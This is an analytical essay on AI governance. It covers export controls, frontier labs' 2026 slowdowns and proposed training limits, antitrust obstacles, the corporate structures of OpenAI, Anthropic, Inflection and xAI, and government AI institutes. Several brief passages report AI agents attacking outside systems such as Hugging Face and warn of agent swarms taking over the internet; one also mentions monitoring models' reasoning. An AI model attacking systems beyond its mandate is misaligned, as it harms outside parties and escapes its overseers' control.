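The clearest attempt to use talent as a choke point was in chipmaking. Wilse-Samson notes that the October 2022 rules restricted Americans from supporting China's advanced chip industry. Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there. BIS refined the restriction a year later to avoid unintended effects. The restriction did not stop American AI researchers from working for Chinese AI developers.

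The US has moved both to ease and to restrict the entry of foreign specialists, for reasons unrelated to slowing AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told officials to make it easier for foreign AI experts to come to the country. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign specialists, saying it would protect American workers. The fee could deter a university or a small safety group, but probably not a frontier developer. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

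Companies make such offers to speed up their own work, but the offers also make it harder for governments and universities to hire the experts they need to examine frontier models.

Shutting out foreign researchers might slow American laboratories, but it would probably help Chinese ones. The research group MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. No government appears to have limited the number of people working on frontier AI as a way to slow its development.

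### How the time was spent

Slowing China does not by itself give safety researchers more time before dangerous capabilities appear, because those capabilities are likely to appear first in the most advanced models, which are American. The controls can delay a second country from getting them, and so reduce some risks of misuse. To gain time for safety as well, the American developers would have to give up some of their lead, for example by holding back a model for three months when they were seven months ahead.

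Export rules never required companies to use their lead for safety work, and companies mostly used it to build faster. Funding for safety research grew, and outside evaluators gained better access to models, but neither change depended on the chip controls.

Many supporters of the controls backed them for reasons other than gaining time for safety. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the AI Overwatch Act, says it will ensure "continued American AI dominance," according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). His bill would require the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy."

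Critics argue that the controls accelerate a race they might have slowed. Suleyman himself called the 2022 rules a declaration of economic war and expected China to retaliate. China has since restricted exports of rare earths, which many electronics manufacturers need, and in July 2026 it denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The controls also make a treaty with China less likely and give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei.

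The controls may also weaken the choke point they rely on. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares them with CoCom, the Western system that restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom's list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged allies to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023) warned that broad restrictions could damage the market dominance of American chip companies, and so weaken a tool that governments might later need for AI safety.

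The best reply is that a larger lead makes restraint easier, since an American company seven months ahead can delay a release without losing its position, while one only two weeks ahead probably can't. This is a good argument for keeping the controls, provided someone uses the lead for restraint. Suleyman's condition would have made American buyers partly responsible for that from the start. There may be little time left to add the condition, because Futurum expects China's AI chips to stop depending on foreign suppliers in 2027 or 2028, as the book's five-year window closes.

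## Safety-minded developers at the frontier

The agenda's fourth step asks critics of AI to help build it, because the people who train frontier models are the ones who can put controls into them. The usual objection is that every careful newcomer also adds to the race. Suleyman's career since 2023 and Anthropic's attempts to slow down in 2026 are both good tests of the argument.

### Why critics should build

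In 2023 Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that safety-minded people inside the laboratories generally believed they had to build AI to make progress on safety. Anyone without access to the newest models would always be "playing catchup by a couple of years." He expected open models, which outsiders can study freely, to stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least five years. This was too pessimistic, since Chinese developers, several of whom publish their weights, have trailed by about seven months on average. Outsiders can now do useful safety research on fairly recent models, but they still can't change how a frontier developer trains its next model.

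Suleyman also thought builders could prove that a safer design was possible. His example was Inflection's chatbot, Pi, which the company deliberately kept from being a general-purpose tool. Pi could not write code, and he said it resisted all known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. But a safer design changes the industry only if competitors copy it. Six months later, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, and the leading developers made coding one of their main products.

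When Rob Wiblin raised the objection about the race, Inflection was planning within 18 months to train models 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time. Suleyman replied that such models would have appeared without him. If so, his presence may not have mattered much. The case for building therefore depends on the claim that a careful developer can change how other companies build, even if it can't change whether they build.

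In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which competitors copy published safety techniques and match responsible practices to avoid losing staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies are then almost always interested in it. This is his own account, and it is favorable to his company. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

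### Suleyman at Microsoft

Inflection had avoided superintelligence, autonomy and recursive self-improvement, but in November 2025 Suleyman launched and took charge of a superintelligence team at Microsoft. He called its goal "humanist superintelligence," meaning very capable systems that work on problems such as medical diagnosis and stay under human control. Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had restricted Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence alone. Suleyman announced the team about a week after the two companies lifted that restriction.

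Suleyman's position on autonomy has shifted less clearly. Microsoft now offers a coding model that it describes as "agentic," meaning that it can carry out a series of steps by itself. The model is much more autonomous than Pi, but less autonomous than the systems Suleyman warned about in 2023, which would set their own goals without human oversight. He had promised to step back from autonomy and self-improvement when it became necessary, but he never said how he would judge when that was, so it would be very hard to show that he had broken the promise.

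On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct. It opened the draft to six weeks of public consultation and plans to use it to guide training from 2027. According to Herrera, the draft centers on human control and the primacy of people, and sets out a chain of command and a list of constraints. A chain of command settles whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. Developers can't yet train models to follow such rules reliably. The rules govern how a model behaves and don't in themselves limit how capable a model Microsoft builds, or how quickly.

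Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* applies only to the company's own MAI models. Microsoft also sells models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, which are covered by their developers' rules. The consultation on the code was due to end in late October, and Microsoft appears not to have published a final version by early December.

### Anthropic's attempt to slow down

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. By 2026, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce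 the risk.

His plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own. He also acknowledged in the essay that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen at Anthropic. Suleyman had said in 2023 that it was one of two capabilities that should give developers pause.

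On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said no incident had prompted the delay and its main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make later models more powerful.

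*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six-week pause "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

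The group got this figure by using its own model of AI progress to simulate a six-week delay to pretraining while other research continued. Anthropic's staff can spend those weeks improving existing models and preparing a better training run, so they lose far less than six weeks of progress. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the lost progress, but even if the true figure were a week, most of the safety gain expected from a six-week delay would disappear. The same reasoning suggests that the delay sets Anthropic back less than Amodei implied.

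The 14-day wait could matter more because it would apply to every new model, not just once. If it stayed in force as AI took over more of the research, the forecasters expect it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which they estimate would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. They generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. All these delays are medians from a wide range of outcomes.

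Lifland welcomed the wait but thought Amodei's plan far too weak, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

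### The pact among laboratories

Sam Altman hinted at a joint safety plan in an interview with Oreskovic (*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026). Days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Yildirim, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, 2026). Suleyman told Fortune that it was time for the industry to coordinate but would not say whether Microsoft was involved in a pact.

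The nearest thing to a pact was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on September 29. Microsoft did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of protection for frontier models: internal controls, a company team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

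The accord is voluntary, and none of its four layers limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may develop it. Trump called it "morally binding." According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters it was only "a start." Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

Talks about pacing continued without an agreement. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon learn how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree. As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced a joint limit.

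### Antitrust law

American antitrust law is one obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among competitors to delay their products could count as such an agreement. Executives can go to prison for the worst violations, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. A safety motive is not a reliable defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

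A company may still delay its own models, as Anthropic did, and Congress may impose a limit on every company. The legal risk arises when companies agree on a limit among themselves. Amodei therefore wants the government to mediate the cooperation or at least permit it. The White House accord gives the companies some political protection for their meetings, but it doesn't change the statute or prevent private lawsuits.

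Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether competitors who slow down together for safety need special protection, or whether existing law can already recognize genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown could also protect the leading companies from competition, and the public would struggle to tell which purpose it served.

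In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. This exemption would not protect an agreement to stop training.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common limit based partly on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A lower loss means better prediction.

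OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of roughly 2.7) and about 0.76 (a perplexity of roughly 2.1) when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

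On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the general idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost." Their essay gives no figure for the first threshold. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, read it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

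A shared limit on perplexity would treat models inconsistently, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, but one company splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. If each model's total loss is 760, the average loss per token is 0.76 for the first and 0.58 for the second. The second model would seem to have passed Pachocki's danger zone, although it predicts the file no better. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, as Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Developers could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would also need a common test text that none of them had used in training.

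Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan raised a more serious objection on December 4. He said a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to expand reinforcement learning instead, which he thought might be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference comes from later training, which perplexity does not measure. Pachocki proposed using other measurements as well, but the companies would have to agree on those too.

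### Whether caution survives competition

There is evidence that competing companies can restrain themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back their most advanced training in the autumn of 2026, despite strong commercial reasons to continue. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman matched Amodei's promise on outside evaluators the same day. OpenAI then published its loss figures, although Pachocki acknowledged that they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic published its own less than two weeks later. This looks much like the imitation that Amodei predicted, which a critic outside the industry could not have started.

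But the restraint has been brief, and each company decided for itself how much to accept. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI announced products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at more than $2 trillion, with a prospectus that warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

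The evidence favors a limited version of the fourth step. Safety-minded developers have spread some safety practices and learned things that outsiders could not, but they have not shown that they can slow the race. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei does not think the industry should regulate itself. OpenAI argues that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground. Nobody can test whether AI would have advanced more slowly or less safely without Anthropic.

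A harder test would be whether a developer accepts a delay long enough for a competitor to overtake it. No frontier developer is known to have done so for safety. Anthropic may face that choice in January if its security and alignment still fall short of the standard it set for its next model.

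## Company structures meant to bind profit to purpose

A developer that holds back a model loses revenue, and the directors who approve the delay usually answer to shareholders. The agenda's fifth step is for founders to choose a legal structure that protects a social purpose from this pressure. Suleyman had tried and failed to get such a structure for DeepMind. He then set up Inflection as a public benefit corporation, and six months after the book came out nearly all of its staff went to Microsoft.

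### Legal forms and who can enforce them

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Courts there rarely overrule an ordinary business decision, so directors can usually defend a safety delay as protecting the company's reputation. Their legal position is weaker when they openly put another aim ahead of shareholders' interests. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defense at Craigslist, the classified advertising site, because its founders had adopted it to preserve the site's community culture and could not show that this benefited shareholders. Shareholders can also vote out a board they dislike without going to court.

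Founders who want a company to serve another purpose have mostly used five tools, alone or in combination:

| Tool | How it works | Who can enforce the purpose in court |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation (Delaware) | Directors must balance profit, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit | Shareholders with at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less |
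| Capped profit | A contract limits what investors can earn, and a charity gets the rest | The parties to the contract, chiefly the charity |
| Nonprofit control | A charity appoints the company's directors | The state attorney general and the charity's own directors |
| Company limited by guarantee (UK) | Members promise a small sum if the company fails, and nobody owns shares | The members, plus the charity authorities if the company is a charity |
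| Trust that elects directors | Trustees with no financial stake choose some of the board | Whoever the trust agreement names |

Delaware's law on benefit corporations does not give the people who are supposed to benefit a right to sue. Someone harmed by an AI system might have an ordinary claim for damages, but could not ask a court to make the directors give more weight to the company's purpose. Even a shareholder with enough stock to sue would probably lose if the directors had no conflict of interest and had informed themselves properly. The law therefore allows directors to pursue a purpose more than it requires them to.

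A profit cap can still allow investors large returns. When OpenAI introduced its cap in 2019, its first outside investors could earn up to 100 times their money, so a $10 million stake could return $1 billion before the charity received any excess. A company limited by guarantee is a stronger safeguard because it has no shares, so an outsider can't buy control of it. But it also can't raise money by selling shares, a serious handicap for a developer that needs billions of dollars for chips.

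A trust set up for a purpose has no human beneficiary who could go to court to enforce it, so its agreement has to give someone else that right. Lawyers who worked on Anthropic's trust wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce it, as could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough.

### Attempts inside Google

DeepMind's founders asked for protection when Google bought the company in 2014. Reporting on a profile in *1843* magazine, 9to5Google describes a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind might create. The companies never publicly named the board's members. According to later press accounts, Elon Musk was a member, and the board met in 2015 at his rocket company, SpaceX.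 Musk helped start OpenAI a few months later. The board seems not to have met again.

The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. In the book, Suleyman describes a "global interest company," in which a separate board of trustees would oversee the directors and explain more of its decisions in public. One version would have made DeepMind a company limited by guarantee. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. Google owned all of DeepMind and paid for its research, so the founders had little to bargain with except their willingness to stay.

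Google also introduced an outside advisory council on March 26, 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year, according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. Within a week one member had declined to serve and Google employees had petitioned against another, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. The petition opposed Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. On April 4 Google dissolved the council in a note added to its original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). The council could only give advice, and no contract or law prevented Google from closing it.

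DeepMind remains an ordinary British company. In *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, its directors report that they considered suppliers, customers and other stakeholders while promoting the company's long-term success. Section 172 requires directors to promote that success for the benefit of the company's members, and Alphabet, Google's parent, owns DeepMind. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis stopped running the unit in August 2026, and his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive.

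### Inflection

Suleyman could choose Inflection's legal form before any investor had a say. Its directors had a legal duty to balance profit against purpose, which DeepMind's founders had never obtained for their company. Inflection raised $225 million in 2022 and another $1.3 billion in June 2023, from Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates and others, at a valuation of about $4 billion.

On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired several Inflection employees. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* that Microsoft had hired almost the entire team, including Suleyman and his co-founder Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also took a non-exclusive license to Inflection's technology. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the deal at $650 million. The Information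 reported at the time that about $620 million of this was for the license and the rest for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring.

Investors did reasonably well. According to the same report, those who invested in 2022 would get back 1.5 times their money, those who invested in 2023 would get back 1.1 times, and all would keep their shares in what was left of the company. If every investor took those terms, the payments would total about $1.77 billion (1.5 × $225 million + 1.1 × $1.3 billion). Microsoft's $650 million covers just over a third of that. The rest presumably came from money Inflection had not yet spent, unless some investors, such as Microsoft itself, took less.

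The CMA opened an inquiry in July 2024 to decide whether hiring a team could count as a merger. It concluded that it could, because the staff and their know-how were the core of the business and, with the license, let Microsoft continue Inflection's product plans. But the authority cleared the deal on September 4 (CMA, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024) because Pi had a very small share of British chatbot use and competitors could easily have copied its distinctive features. The CMA later decided that Microsoft's much larger partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for merger review (CMA, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023).

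The US Federal Trade Commission looked into whether Microsoft had arranged the deal to avoid notifying the government of a merger. It appears not to have brought a case. A merger inquiry would have been a poor way to protect Inflection's purpose, since competition officials consider whether customers will lose a useful alternative, not how carefully the buyer will build AI.

What remained of Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses under a new chief executive, Sean White. He said in late 2024 that the company was no longer trying to build the next generation of frontier models.

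The benefit form didn't stop the deal because it governs directors' decisions, and the company's value had been in people who were free to resign. California, where Inflection had its headquarters, doesn't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. The directors did have to approve the license, but they could plausibly argue that Inflection couldn't keep up with much richer rivals and would help nobody by spending the last of its money. Only shareholders could have challenged them, and the shareholders were getting back more than they had invested. The technology and the team moved to Microsoft, which had no legal duty to pursue Inflection's purpose.

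### OpenAI

On paper, OpenAI's structure was stronger than Inflection's. It began in 2015 as a charity, and when it created a company to raise money in 2019, the charity's board kept full control. Investors had no vote and agreed in writing that the mission came before their returns.

That board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to resign, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Nobody needed to dispute the board's authority in court, because the company would have had almost no staff left if the board had stood by its decision. Four months later, Microsoft made a similar move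 at Inflection, hiring most of its staff.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume, because the directors gave his lack of candor as their reason and a later independent review traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. But it showed that a board can have the right to remove a chief executive and still be unable to enforce the removal if it hasn't persuaded the staff.

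In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a benefit corporation that its parent charity would no longer control. Former employees and other charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were already examining the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI said the charity would stay in charge. The restructuring of October 28, 2025, abolished the cap on profits and gave the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion at OpenAI's $500 billion valuation. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

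The two attorneys general attached conditions more precise than anything in Delaware's benefit corporation law. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. Public officials negotiated these terms and can go to court over them, which no outsider could have done for Inflection.

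The arrangement still has a weakness, since nearly the same people sat on both boards at the start. A foundation with most of its wealth in one company also has a financial reason to let that company grow. OpenAI was widely reported to be planning a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026), and a listing would let the foundation see every day what a cautious decision costs it.

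Musk tried a different way to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose when he sued it in 2024, arguing among other things that he had donated on the understanding that it would remain a charity. Donors usually can't enforce a charity's general purpose, so his case depended on showing that OpenAI had made him specific promises. A federal judge refused in March 2025 to halt the restructuring while the case continued, and ruled in January 2026 that a jury should hear it.

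### xAI

Musk's own AI company, xAI, gave up its public purpose much more easily. He set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. It had dropped that status by May 2024, while he was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission, but CNBC did not report the change until August 2025. No charity or trust had any control over xAI, and Musk and his investors had no reason to object.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, raising $75 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

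Delaware also made it easier in 2020 for a company to stop being a benefit corporation. The board must propose the change, and an ordinary majority of shareholder votes is then enough to approve it, unless the company's charter sets a higher bar. Anyone who controls the board and enough shareholder votes can therefore remove the purpose clause.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to divide that control. It is a Delaware benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that pays no money but lets it elect a majority of the board.

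When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it added a second special share for its seven founders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the company's leaders previously had no extra voting power and that the new share was meant to protect them from outside shareholders. The company justified the share by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

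The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which is enough to fill all three of those seats. Buyers of ordinary shares divide the other 49.9% and can't elect anyone without the founders. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but their class of stock has no general vote.

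A committee of the board can reject the trust's choice for one of those four seats and put the decision to an employee vote, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The committee can do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. So the trust can fill three seats on its own authority and the founders can fill three, while the seventh may depend on employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly interprets the structure as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left.

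The trust was also entitled to a board majority that it did not hold for part of 2026. One of its directors resigned in May, and it had not named a replacement by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). That left three directors on each side. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke tied votes, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote in any dispute with the trust's directors.

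Outsiders have had trouble judging how independent the trust is. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, calls it opaque, and loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public shortly before the listing. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. In October the four trustees were a global health expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security specialist and a physicist. None is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

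Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which gives the trust's directors a chance to stop them. That might matter in a deal like Inflection's, but it would not stop Anthropic's researchers from resigning and joining a competitor.

### How the listing changes the pressure

Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its stock market listing, and the price closed at $88.91 on November 20. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for a company that has to balance their interests against humanity's, but there was little sign of this in the first days. Anthropic became the most valuable company with benefit corporation status, as The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) had expected.

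The listing also greatly lowered the stake needed to sue over Anthropic's purpose. While the company was private, a plaintiff needed 2% of its shares, worth about $19 billion at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Now $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. A wealthy individual or a small foundation that cares about AI safety could buy that many and sue, but would still face judges who defer to directors.

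Suppliers may have more influence than small shareholders. Zinner reports that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. Several companies that sell it chips or computing capacity also own its stock. Their shares carry no general vote, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used these rights to pressure the company.

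### When a purpose clause binds

Purpose clauses have most clearly restrained AI companies when someone outside the company had the legal power to block a decision and was willing to use it. The attorneys general had that power over OpenAI in 2025 and won specific terms. DeepMind's ethics board may have had similar power under a contract, but the board seems to have stopped meeting. At Inflection and xAI, only the investors could have objected, and they had been paid or were in favor.

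Even a strong legal right over a frontier developer depends on its staff, because the company can lose most of its value in a weekend if they leave. OpenAI's employees used that leverage to bring back a chief executive. They could also use it against one who dropped a safety commitment, and that possibility supports purpose-driven company forms better than their record in court does. A company that writes a purpose into its charter may attract people who take it seriously and would resist leaders who ignored it. Amodei's account of recruits who choose an employer for its safety practices supports this, though nobody appears to have measured how much the legal form itself matters to them.

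Public benefit status can also make caution easier for directors who already want it. According to the TechCrunch report, it helps shield Anthropic's board from investors who might sue over a costly safety decision. Some founders still choose this structure. Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation with Google as an investor.

Ten days after the offering closed, Anthropic announced its six-week delay to pretraining. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus in October that the company would not slow down alone, so the delay went further than a careful reader had expected. But the directors of an ordinary company could probably also have defended six weeks as insurance against an expensive accident. A year's delay would be a much harder test of the structure, because Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the $70.7 billion and its public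 purpose doesn't excuse it from paying.

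## Government expertise and licensing

The agenda's sixth step asks governments to write laws that, unlike a company's charter, can bind every developer, and to hire people who understand what they are regulating. Suleyman and Bhaskar want states to build technology themselves, keep a public record of the harm technology does, and license the developers of the most capable systems. They also want states to shift taxes from labor toward capital and pay for large-scale retraining. By December 2026 several governments had expertise in frontier AI, but no democracy appeared to have a general rule requiring developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

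In their 2023 essay *The AI power paradox*, Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that developers should have to prove that systems above some reasonable threshold are safe. They welcomed the July 2023 commitments but did not consider them a substitute for binding law. They also wrote that governments "neither understand nor control AI" and concluded that companies should help write the rules. But a regulator that gets all its knowledge from companies can't judge their proofs of safety, so the state needs its own experts for licensing to work.

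States have mostly built computers for AI rather than trained frontier models. Switzerland went further in September 2025, when two public universities and the national supercomputing center released a language model called Apertus. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this model took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of what Inflection's planned chips could have done in 90 days.

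### Three government institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024. The three differ most in funding and legal powers.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US center (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Small team, no permanent director | More than 125 in 2025, many of them not working on frontier safety |
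| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary access, plus a legal right to demand it |
| Power over developers | None | None | Fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. Despite the new name, it also continued to study how people might lose control of AI.

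The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it the industry's main contact in government and told it to assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation. That September it published an evaluation finding DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wider shift in federal policy from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

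In the autumn of 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. President Trump had told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

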